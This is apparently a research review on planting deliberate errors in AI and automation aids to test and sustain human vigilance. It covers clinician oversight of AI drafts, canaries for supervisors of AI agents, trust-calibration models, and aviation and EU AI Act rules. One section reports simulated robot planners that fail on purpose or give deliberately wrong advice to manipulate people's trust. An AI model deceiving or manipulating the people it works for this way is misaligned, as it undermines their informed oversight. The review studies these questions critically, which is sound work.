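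The average also understates the effect on people who saw the training, because employees who never clicked never saw it. The share who had clicked rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, and was perhaps 30% at a typical point in the trial. If the whole benefit came from that 30%, their failure rate fell by five or six percentage points. A reliance drill that corrects only the people who fail it would also leave the others untrained, and at four or five drills a year it would reach people slowly.

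The trial also doesn't show how much the tests themselves matter, because the control group received the same fake emails and knew that simulations took place. The comparison measures only the effect of the training page. Regular tests might keep all employees more alert than no tests at all. In a later experiment by Lain and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues review, employees who received an email warning them about the consequences of failing again did as well as those who received training. This result fits this possibility and suggests that the reminder mattered more than the training content, which supports Hunter and colleagues' plan to start with a simple warning.

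Evidence for the next step, a course for users who keep failing, is much weaker. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. In another study that Ho and colleagues cite, employees who had failed at least five simulations had to take intensive training and still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards. But those colleagues had been less prone to fail from the start, so the training may have helped somewhat.

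Doctors might respond more strongly to a reliance drill than employees did to these pages. Employees tend to regard email security as a distraction from their work, but reading a draft reply is part of treating a patient, and an error that could have harmed that patient is hard to dismiss. However, ignoring a suspicious email usually does little harm, while ignoring sound medical advice can harm someone, so a drill has to make doctors better at telling good advice from bad. That is harder than making them generally more suspicious.

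The large differences between emails also make progress harder to measure. If a hospital's doctors caught 50% of planted errors one year and 70% the next, easier errors could explain the whole improvement. To tell whether the corrections had helped, the hospital would need to assign errors at random from a fixed set and keep a comparison group that received no corrections.

### Whether doctors should be the safeguard

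Drills rest on the assumption that doctors can learn to check AI reliably, which several medical commentators doubt. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that human vigilance is too unreliable to depend on for the safe use of AI, and they suggest design strategies to make it more effective.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in the BMJ, argues that relying on clinicians to review AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its opening example, a specialist judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the AI's assessment could lead to unnecessary treatment. Overriding it means extra paperwork and, if the AI was right, harm to the patient and legal liability for the doctor. The article calls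 it a "fragile assumption" that doctors can care for patients and also reliably correct complex AI systems.

This dilemma makes a reliance drill less fair than it appears. Doctors already face a penalty for wrongly overriding the AI, and the drill adds one for wrongly accepting its advice, without giving them more time or information. Similarly, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that doctors face an "almost superhuman" burden because hospitals expect them to reduce errors by relying on AI but also hold them responsible for knowing when to override it.

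Other critics accept a role for doctors but want to change the conditions they work in. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often turn human review into cursory approval. According to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, effective oversight requires that doctors know the system and have time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A drill can teach doctors more about how the AI fails, but it doesn't give them the time, the authority or a way to intervene.

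Some arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 AI drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch a third of them, so about 33 reach patients. If drills raised the catch rate to a half, 25 would reach patients. If the AI's error rate were halved instead and doctors still caught a third, about 17 would. Few managers would expect drills to raise the catch rate that much, given the results at UC San Diego Health, though halving the error rate may not be easy either.

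The critics have a stronger case against using drills to keep doctors vigilant than against using them to measure how many errors doctors catch. A hospital that relies on doctors' review to keep its AI safe should know how many errors the review catches. If its doctors missed as many errors as the doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues did, the hospital would have good reason to give them fewer drafts to review or to demand a better AI from the supplier.

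### Planted checks for people who supervise AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making purchases, and often ask a person to approve individual steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who approve a long series of steps stop paying close attention. One possible countermeasure they list is the canary, a known error that an organisation would plant in an agent's output. If the supervisor missed it, the organisation would take this as a sign that the supervisor's judgement had declined.

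A reliance drill is meant to find people who trust AI too much. Mitchell and colleagues also want to detect when a person is too tired to supervise, so a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One advantage is that this method doesn't depend on supervisors noticing their own tiredness.

A single miss is a poor guide to fatigue, however. Suppose a supervisor is tired 20% of the time and catches 80% of canaries when alert but only 40% when tired. After one miss, the chance that the supervisor is tired is

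(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%.

More than half of the breaks would therefore go to alert people who had missed one canary. After two misses in a row, the chance that the supervisor is not alert rises to 69%, if the supervisor stays in the same state and each canary is an independent test. An unnecessary break does little harm, but unnecessary retraining wastes time and may cause resentment.

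Mitchell and colleagues warn that canaries are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people work towards it. Supervisors judged on canaries might learn to recognise the planted errors and overlook natural ones, a problem airports face with unrealistic images of weapons.

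Planted errors carry an added danger with agents, because approval can trigger an action immediately. A canary that proposed deleting the wrong folder would be safe only if the software blocked the deletion even after the supervisor approved it. Developers also sometimes use people's approvals to train their systems. Mitchell and colleagues fear that careless approvals could teach agents to produce output that people approve without much thought. Organisations that use canaries would therefore need to keep approvals of planted errors out of the training data, or the agent might learn to repeat the errors.

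## Matching the amount of error to the operator's trust

With a fixed rate of planted errors, an operator who already checks the aid carefully gets as many errors as one who never checks it. A more ambitious proposal is a control loop that estimates how much the operator trusts the aid, compares that with the aid's true reliability, and changes the aid's behaviour to close the gap. Researchers have tested parts of such a loop, mostly with warnings and explanations instead of errors. No published experiment seems to have used estimates of trust to decide when to plant errors in real people's work.

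### Measuring trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used four questions by Bonnie Muir, such as how far people could count on a robot to do its job, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Such ratings are easy to collect, but asking for them interrupts the work.

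It is also unclear how closely operators' trust ratings match how much they check the automation. *Trust in Automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported that operators used automation they trusted, and monitored it less as their trust increased. Bagheri and Jamieson found no link between rated trust and monitoring, though with 24 participants they could easily have missed a moderate one. Bailey and Scerbo found only tentative evidence of a link.

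A US Army study casts doubt on using trust ratings even to predict whether people will switch automation on. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators do four tasks at once in a simulation, over four five-minute trials. The aviators could hand any task to automation that was about 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general attitude to automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it, and its reliability made no significant difference to their use.

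The type of task mattered more. The aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of the 68 trials, but system monitoring in only 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to turn on the automation when their workload was high. Five minutes may be too short to notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability, and 17 people are too few to rule out a weak effect of trust. The study also measured how much the aviators used the automation, not how well they checked it.

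*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. People may rely on a system partly to save time or reduce their workload, so their reliance may not match their trust. A busy nurse, for example, may accept a recommendation without believing it is especially trustworthy.

Many researchers therefore measure behaviour instead. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they commonly count how often users agree with an AI and follow its predictions, and use this count to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, although the two concepts differ. Agreement can also be misleading. If a user is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions and an aid in 90%, and their errors are independent, they will agree 74% of the time even if the user never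 looks at the aid.

A better method is to have users answer first and count how often they switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) did this with people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. People switched more often when they had reported more trust in the AI after the previous question, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are between averages for each level of trust, so they overstate how well a rating predicts a single decision. Asking for an initial answer also makes people do the thinking that a complacent user would skip.

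Eye-tracking doesn't interrupt the operator. Lu and Sarter have used it to classify people's trust in real time, according to *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021). But it requires special equipment and can't detect when people are "looking but not seeing," as some students were in the Berlin experiments. Other researchers have used brain activity and skin conductance, but Ranes and colleagues think such physiological measures are closer to measuring stress than trust.

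If the aim is to make operators check more, the most direct measure is how often they check. Software for reviewing drafts or scans could record whether a doctor opened the patient's file, much as the Berlin spacecraft simulation recorded which readings students opened. A control loop could use this record instead of estimating trust, though people can open a file without reading it.

### Comparing trust with reliability

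*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that compares a user's trust in an AI with the AI's trustworthiness during use. In one session on legal questions, a participant without legal expertise started with a trust score of 0.66, while the AI's trustworthiness score was 0.93. When the AI's score fell to 0.73, the participant's trust did not change. At the next step, the participant's trust rose to 0.88 although the AI had not improved, so the participant went from trusting it too little to trusting it too much. Across all 144 recorded steps, people's trust barely responded when the AI got worse.

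Another approach is to compare the aid with the person. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define over-trust as believing that an aid is better than oneself at a task when it is actually worse. If people choose the aid for a task they would do better themselves, the system can infer over-trust without asking them. This definition suits a choice between manual and automatic work better than it suits monitoring, because an operator should sometimes check even an aid that is far more accurate than any person.

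The thermostat idea therefore has a flaw. Suppose an aid is right 99.9% of the time and its operator knows this. The loop makes no adjustment because trust already matches reliability, but an operator who checks only as often as that reliability warrants may still miss most of the aid's failures. A designer who wants more checking must either push trust below the aid's true reliability, making that trust less accurate, or give the operator another reason to check.

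The loop also needs a current estimate of the aid's reliability. Researchers can set that reliability in a laboratory. In real use, a system that detected that its aid had become unreliable could warn the operator or switch the aid off. The operator's vigilance matters most for failures that the system doesn't detect, and comparing the operator's trust with the system's own reliability estimate can't reveal those.

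### How trust falls and recovers

In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) studied how trust changes over time in people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Trust fell when a fault occurred and recovered gradually. They described this with a "trust transfer function", in which trust depends on its previous level, the plant's performance and recent faults. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments that also recorded operators' confidence in their own manual control. People tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

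A toy model with invented numbers shows what this pattern implies for planted errors. Let trust T lie between 0 and 1. After each correct output it rises by 0.02(1 − T), and after each error that the operator notices it falls by 0.3T. If the operator notices errors in a share q of cases, the rises and falls balance when

T = 0.02(1 − q)/[0.02(1 − q) + 0.3q].

| Cases with a noticed error | Level at which trust settles |
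|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.87 |
| 2% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.38 |

Trust falls much faster than it recovers. One noticed error reduces it from 0.9 to 0.63, and it takes about 65 correct outputs in a row to bring it back. A designer could use the formula to choose an error rate. For example, keeping trust at 0.9 requires noticed errors in about 0.7% of cases.

An error lowers trust only if the operator notices it. An unnoticed error looks like a correct output, so in this model it raises trust slightly. If an aid errs in 5% of cases and its operator notices only 30% of the errors, trust settles at 0.81, compared with 0.56 if the operator notices all of them.

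The problem gets worse if trusting operators notice less. Suppose an operator with trust T notices a share 1 − T of errors, so that someone with a trust of 0.9 notices one in ten. Trust in an aid that errs in fewer than about 6.7% of cases then keeps rising until the operator notices almost no errors. Adding a few more errors without revealing them would not stop this, and it would least affect the operators who most need correction. Planted errors can stop the rise only if someone reveals the ones the operator misses. If the system plants errors in 2% of cases and reveals every one, trust can't settle above 0.77, however inattentive the operator is.

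### What people learn from changing reliability

Real people learn less uniformly than the toy model assumes. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 240 students in three experiments on classifying ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning, for example from 95% to 55%. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but never fully caught up, and the aid's most recent result strongly influenced them.

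The researchers compared seven models of learning, and also tested the possibility that people did not learn at all. The best overall combined a slow learner and a fast one. Each adjusts its estimate r after every case according to

new r = r + α(outcome − r),

where the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the speed of learning. People report the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one.

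The average values from one condition were 0.03 for the slow speed, 0.35 for the fast speed and 0.31 for the threshold. With these values, someone who starts with both estimates at 90% will report 87% after one error, but 38% after a second in a row. One correct result then brings the report back to 85%. Two planted errors close together might therefore lower an operator's estimate much more than two spread over a week, but the estimate could recover almost at once.

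This model did not fit everyone. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, a model that assumed no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. It fitted especially well when reliability fell only briefly from 90% to 70%. A loop that assumed every operator responds like the average one would keep making adjustments for some operators whose opinion of the aid hardly changes.

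Trust did not follow reliability in an experiment that Holland and Neyedli (2025) describe in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. Eighty people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, with help from an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in steps of ten points. They learned the right answer after each of the 300 images. Those who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after its reliability had fallen to chance. Their accuracy fell as the aid got worse, which suggests that they kept following it.

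The wording of the questions may explain part of the contrast. Strickland's students estimated a probability after every case, while Holland and Neyedli's participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system after every ten images. People may know that an aid has just made several mistakes without changing their general opinion of it. A feedback loop that adjusts the number of planted errors to the operator's trust could therefore call for many errors or few, depending on which kind of question it uses.

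Long experience may also make trust harder to change. Guo and colleagues model trust as the share of all experience with a robot that has been good, with extra weight for failures. If a failure counts five times as much as a success, one failure lowers trust from 100% to 67% after 10 successes, but only to 99.5% after 1,000. In the toy model, a single error reduces trust by 30% in either case. Experiments that last an hour or two can't show which model better describes an operator with ten years of experience, so they provide little basis for setting an error rate at work.

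### Robots that fail on purpose

Chen and colleagues designed a robot planner that treats a person's trust as a hidden quantity and infers it from what the person does. The planner predicts how each robot action will change that trust and searches for the sequence of actions with the highest expected total reward. The researchers fitted the trust model to data from 222 people who watched videos of a robot arm clearing a table and chose whether to intervene.

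The table held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The team scored 1 point for each bottle the robot cleared, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team lost nothing if the robot dropped a bottle, 4 points if it dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass. If the person stepped in and moved an object, the team scored nothing for it.

In experiments with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory, the robot never failed. The planner made it start with the bottles, to build trust, and leave the glass until last. A robot that ignored trust started with the glass, and people often stopped it. With the trust-aware planner, people intervened for the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory. The teams also scored significantly more points in both experiments. These results show that taking trust into account when planning can help people who trust a robot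 too little.

Chen and colleagues studied deliberate failure only in simulation. They assumed the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time, which made it better for the person to step in. They also let the robot fail on purpose, and they cut the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3 points. The robot then started with the can to test the simulated person's trust. If the person let it continue, which suggested high trust, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass, so that the person was likely to intervene by then.

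This strategy averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of failing on purpose, because the two strategies have different goals. When the robot could not fail on purpose, the planner instead had it reach for the glass first, while trust was still low.

Whether deliberate failure is worthwhile also depends on the reduced reward for bottles. Leaving the glass to a robot that drops it 90% of the time loses an average of 7.8 points. Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points at the reduced reward, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, it would have to make a rescue at least 38 percentage points more likely. Deliberate failure is therefore worthwhile only when the sacrificed work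 has almost no value and the later mistake is very serious.

The robot in this example could also predict that it would probably drop the glass. Chen and colleagues had it communicate by failing because their robot arm could not speak, but most software can display a warning. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) extends this kind of planning to what the person and the robot believe about each other's intentions and abilities, and reports that calibrating these beliefs improved team performance and trust.

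A planner that relies on a mistaken assumption about people may also manipulate them. Guo and colleagues simulated a robot that scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They compared a person who ignores advice from a distrusted robot with one who does the opposite. In the second case, the planner kept trust low and gave deliberately wrong recommendations so that the person would do the right thing. Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust early in the mission, with little loss of performance in the simulation. They warn that in the long run such manipulation could lead people to stop using the robot.

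### Warnings and explanations triggered by trust

Loops that give people information instead of planted errors have better experimental support. Okamura and Yamada had people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, people could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable before a thunderstorm began and 50% reliable during it. A gauge on the screen showed its reliability throughout. In most groups, people who repeatedly chose automatic inspection during the storm received a warning.

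| Warning | Manual inspections during the storm | Correct results during the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 37% | 62% |
| Sound | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 63% | 72% |

The message said only that the choice might not be a good idea. People who saw it inspected manually far more often than people who got no warning, and were significantly better at telling damaged roads from sound ones. The five groups did not differ significantly in correct results. Another weakness of the study is that its results include only the 116 people who finished, out of 194 who started.

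People who inspected manually during the storm were right about 86% of the time, so even those who saw the written message would have done better inspecting everything themselves. The group without warnings hardly changed its behaviour, despite the gauge, the thunder and the darkened screen. A timely message apparently changed behaviour more than a permanent display of the aid's reliability did, without making the aid any worse.

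Srinivasan and Thomason tested a feedback loop that responds to both low and high trust. After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then gave people reasons to believe the AI when their trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when their trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy when trust was very low or high from 58.4% to 67.8%. When trust was high, people switched to the AI's wrong answers 42.4% of the time instead of 56.4%. Showing explanations all the time generally helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them carefully.

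A forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced acceptance of wrong answers. A false message that the AI was thinking did not improve how people with low trust used its advice. The groups in all these experiments had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public each. Explanations also changed people's later trust, so the moments of high trust in one group may not be fully comparable with those in another.

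These loops depended on asking people to rate their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried five ways of inferring trust from earlier answers and results, but the estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.25 to 0.51). None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting very high or very low trust. F1 combines the share of such moments that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. If both shares are 50%, the method misses half of these moments, and half of its interventions come at the wrong time.

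An unnecessary explanation wastes a few seconds, but a planted error could make an operator who already distrusts the aid reject good advice. A system that plants errors therefore needs much better estimates of trust than one that offers explanations. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a learning algorithm to indicate when people should rely on an AI. The method improved results on data from earlier studies, but the researchers have yet to test its effect on live users.

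### Rules for rate, timing, stakes and feedback

These models, together with the proposals for reliance drills, suggest four rules for planting errors.

| Choice | Proposed rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Plant only as many errors as it takes to reach the desired level of checking | Models of learning, with no test of planted errors |
| Timing | Intervene when people rely on the aid too much | Experiments with warnings, explanations and pauses, but not errors |
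| Stakes | Plant errors only where a missed one does little harm | Simulated robots, and long use of artificial targets at airports |
| Feedback | Reveal every planted error promptly | Chatbot experiments, and a phishing trial with a small benefit |

The rate of planted errors should depend on how many natural errors people already notice. In the toy model, an operator who notices natural errors in 2% of cases has a trust of 0.77 without any planted ones. If there were no natural errors, a reliance drill in one case per 1,000 would leave trust at about 0.99. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams, and people who saw more errors used it less. But a designer wants people to keep using a good aid and to check it.

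Ratings of trust may be a poor guide to when to plant an error. In the Berlin experiment with 88 students, trust recovered after an early failure, but the students kept checking thoroughly. A system that responded to their ratings would have planted another, unnecessary error, which it could have avoided by tracking how much they checked instead.

The rule on stakes depends on caution spreading from minor matters to important ones. Chen and colleagues' model represents trust as a single number, so a dropped bottle automatically makes people worry about the glass. They acknowledge that people may trust different functions of a machine to different degrees. The Berlin students who had seen the aid miss faults did not become more careful about its wrong diagnoses. Similarly, a doctor who catches a planted error in a reply about opening hours may check such replies more closely without becoming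 more careful about drug doses.

Designers also have to choose how obvious the errors should be. Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in how much trust people lost after an AI's errors on easier and harder diagrams, although people might be expected to lose more trust in an AI that fails at something easy. If that holds elsewhere, designers could plant errors on easy tasks, where operators are more likely to notice them, without damaging trust more than errors on hard tasks would. But operators who catch obvious errors may not be ready for the subtle ones that a good aid is more likely to make.

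### When operators know they are being managed

The rule on feedback makes it impossible to keep the loop secret, because an operator learns that the organisation plants errors as soon as the system reveals the first one. Chen and colleagues' assumption that people do not expect a robot to deceive them on purpose would then no longer hold.

Once operators know about the planted errors, they learn less about the aid from each error. Suppose an operator notices errors in 5% of cases but attributes 80% of them to tests and ignores those when judging the aid. In the toy model, trust then settles at 0.86 instead of 0.56. Ignoring planted errors may be sensible, because they don't show how often the aid fails by itself. But the operator may also dismiss a real error as a test, unless the system identifies planted errors immediately and the operator knows that any other error is real.

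Operators may still check more because they don't want to fail a test. Airport screeners know that some of the weapons they see are fictional, but the system still gives them a reason to search every bag. The errors then work as an incentive, so the loop doesn't need to change what people believe about the aid. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that an AI is modelling their trust. An incentive can still work after users are told this, unlike a scheme that depends on making the aid seem worse than it is.

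Disclosure also lets operators influence the loop. If high trust ratings lead to more planted errors, people who want fewer interruptions can report low trust. If the system instead measures how often they check, they can open every file for a week, wait for the errors to become rarer, and then check less. An organisation could prevent this by planting some errors at random, regardless of how people behave, but its most careful operators would then get planted errors too, which the loop was meant to avoid.

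## What the rules allow and what could be used instead

Regulations may forbid an organisation from planting errors in an alarm or decision aid. Aviation regulators require designers to keep unnecessary alerts out of airliner cockpits, and the EU will soon require high-risk AI systems to be accurate and consistent. Neither rule prevents organisations from staging failures in a simulator or using remedies that don't change the aid's accuracy, such as displaying a confidence level for each case.

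### Alerts in airliner cockpits

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates crew alerts on large airliners through *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, which took effect in January 2011. The rule requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, and in particular to prevent any alert that is "inappropriate or unnecessary".

*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA's guidance on the rule, defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, but in a situation that doesn't call for an alert. A planted false alarm would count as a nuisance alert, because the system would produce it by design.

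A low alarm threshold is easier to defend. Under the guidance, designers should avoid false and nuisance alerts "as much as possible" while still providing reliable alerts when the crew needs them. A designer can therefore accept some false alarms to reduce misses, but could hardly add more just to keep the crew attentive. The FAA warns that frequent false alarms increase workload and reduce confidence in the system, so a crew may ignore a real alert. Manufacturers may show compliance in ways other than those the guidance describes, but they must comply with the rule itself.

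Planted misses would be no easier to justify. Under the same guidance, a manufacturer's safety analysis has to consider what happens if a system and its alert both fail. Withholding an alert on purpose would create this combination whenever a real fault occurred.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has almost the same rule, *CS 25.1322*. In its *Comment Response Document* (2011), EASA reports that it and the FAA had removed all technical differences between their versions. The document also records that Airbus asked EASA to let manufacturers leave an alert on after its cause had gone, if they could justify doing so. EASA refused because such an alert would mislead the crew.

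### The FAA's advice on complacency

The FAA's Human Factors Design Standard covers systems that the agency itself buys, such as air traffic control equipment. The 2003 edition requires automation to provide accurate and reliable information, but acknowledges that constant high reliability may make users complacent, citing the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh among others.

However, the standard does not recommend varying an aid's reliability. It requires automation to behave predictably, make its failures obvious and tell users when its performance declines. An aid whose reliability was secretly lowered for some periods would break all three requirements.

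To keep users attentive, the FAA instead recommends periods of manual control during long stretches of automation. It also advises against more than 20 minutes of pure monitoring at a time, and suggests making automated and non-automated information equally prominent so users can compare them. These are recommendations ("should"), while accuracy and predictability are requirements ("shall"), so a designer can't sacrifice accuracy to follow the advice on attention. Manual control has some experimental support, including with pilots. The 20-minute limit looks less certain, because the airport screeners in Buser's experiment were no worse at recognising threats after an hour.

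### Medical alarms

The international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, is a less direct obstacle to deliberate false alarms. It specifies how high-, medium- and low-priority alarms should look and sound, and how staff can silence them. But it leaves the choice of which conditions should trigger an alarm to the manufacturer or to the standard for the particular device. It sets no general limit on false alarms, so adding a few deliberately would not automatically breach it.

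The manufacturer would still have to justify planted alarms, because the wider IEC 60601 series requires a risk management process. The manufacturer would need to show that the alarms prevented more harm than they caused, which would be very difficult on a busy ward given the evidence on alarm fatigue.

### Accuracy and oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will impose further requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems for analysing and filtering job applications are also high-risk. The Act would therefore cover an AI like the ones Dell'Acqua gave to recruiters.

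artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the central requirement, which is that high-risk systems achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under the European Commission's version of *Article 15*, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must also declare its accuracy in the instructions for use.

"Appropriate" accuracy does not have to be the highest possible. A provider could try to defend selling a 75% accurate recruiting AI when it also had an 85% accurate one, but it would need better evidence than Dell'Acqua's fragile result. An aid that alternated between good and bad periods, the form of degradation that did best in the laboratory, would be the hardest to defend under the Act because it would be inconsistent by design.

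In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to detect anomalies, override its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that this oversight is meant especially for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, which include accuracy. It would therefore be odd to read Article 14 as permission to reduce accuracy so that people have more to oversee.

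The duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and they examine how hard this duty would be to enforce. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors followed planted errors even after completing a 20-hour course on AI, which supports their concern. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose the more demanding standard of judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

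Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, crews of two did no better than individuals, but the crew members worked together. If two people each caught a third of the errors independently, they would catch 56% between them. They would catch fewer if the second person knew what the first had decided, or if both found the same errors hard to see.

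None of these requirements applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements to these dates. Civil aviation keeps its own rules, but under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules for AI safety components.

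### Simulators, training modes and intercepted drills

These rules cover aircraft and AI systems in service, so they leave far more freedom in training. On a plain reading, they apply to each form of degradation as follows.

| Form | Alerts in an airliner cockpit | High-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Varying reliability | Not acceptable | Conflicts with the requirement to perform consistently |
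| Lower accuracy throughout | Not acceptable | Possible if the provider declares the accuracy and can defend it as appropriate |
| Lower alarm threshold | Acceptable for avoiding misses | Possible on the same terms |
| Failures shown in training | Outside the alerting rule | Outside the accuracy requirement |
| Planted errors that software intercepts | Still unnecessary alerts | Unsettled |

An instructor can trigger a false fire warning in a simulator without affecting the design of any aircraft. Such exercises also fit the FAA's advice to train people to recognise when automation may be unreliable. A hospital can run similar exercises with invented patients and a separate copy of its AI. The main risk is that someone leaves a training mode on, so the screen should show clearly when it is on, and the software should keep the exercise separate from real records.

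Intercepted drills are harder to classify. A fictional cockpit alert would distract the crew even if the software cancelled it seconds later, but a planted error that never leaves an email system's outbox does not make the doctor's final messages less accurate. If an AI's drafts are right 95% of the time and the hospital plants one error in every 1,000, the doctor sees drafts that are right about 94.9% of the time, and the provider could declare both figures.

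Article 14 may even help the case for drills. It allows providers to build oversight measures into a system or to identify measures for the organisation that uses it, and a drill could be either. A hospital would take less legal risk by asking the supplier to include a drill function than by altering a high-risk system itself. If its alteration counted as a substantial modification, the Act would treat the hospital as the provider, with a provider's duties.

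### Deceiving staff and exposing patients

A drill gives doctors false information about a real patient and relies on them believing it for a while. Doctors may reasonably object that an employer should not undermine the tools it tells them to use, especially if it also punishes those who are fooled. Patients can object that nobody asked them whether their correspondence could contain deliberately false information, and that the drill may delay their replies.

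Supporters can answer that patients already face a risk they never agreed to, because doctors like those Biro and colleagues studied miss most of the errors in AI-drafted replies. A hospital that has never measured how many errors its doctors catch can't warn patients about this risk. Avoiding drills means the hospital doesn't deceive its doctors, but it may expose more patients to errors the AI makes on its own.

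Which risk is greater depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose a hospital plants 1,000 errors in a million drafts, its doctors miss two thirds of them, and the software fails to intercept 1% of the ones they miss. About seven planted errors then reach patients. If 5% of the drafts also contain a natural error, each percentage point by which drills raise the catch rate stops 500 of those 50,000 natural errors. If the AI makes only one natural error in 10,000 drafts, each percentage point stops just one. Drills would then have to raise the catch rate by about seven points to offset the seven planted errors, assuming that both kinds do equal harm. The patients' objection is therefore strongest when the AI is very reliable, which is also when complacency is most likely.

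The American Psychological Association's ethics code applies to psychologists' research, not hospital management, but its test for deception is useful here. The code permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. Researchers must also explain the deception as early as they can. A hospital applying this test should first ask whether an honest remedy would work as well.

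Telling staff that drills will happen, without saying when, answers much of their objection. Airport screeners and the employees in the phishing trial worked under this arrangement. Each test still misleads people briefly, but they know that tests are part of the job. Doctors can also negotiate the terms beforehand, such as a ban on drills during emergencies or on using the results to set pay.

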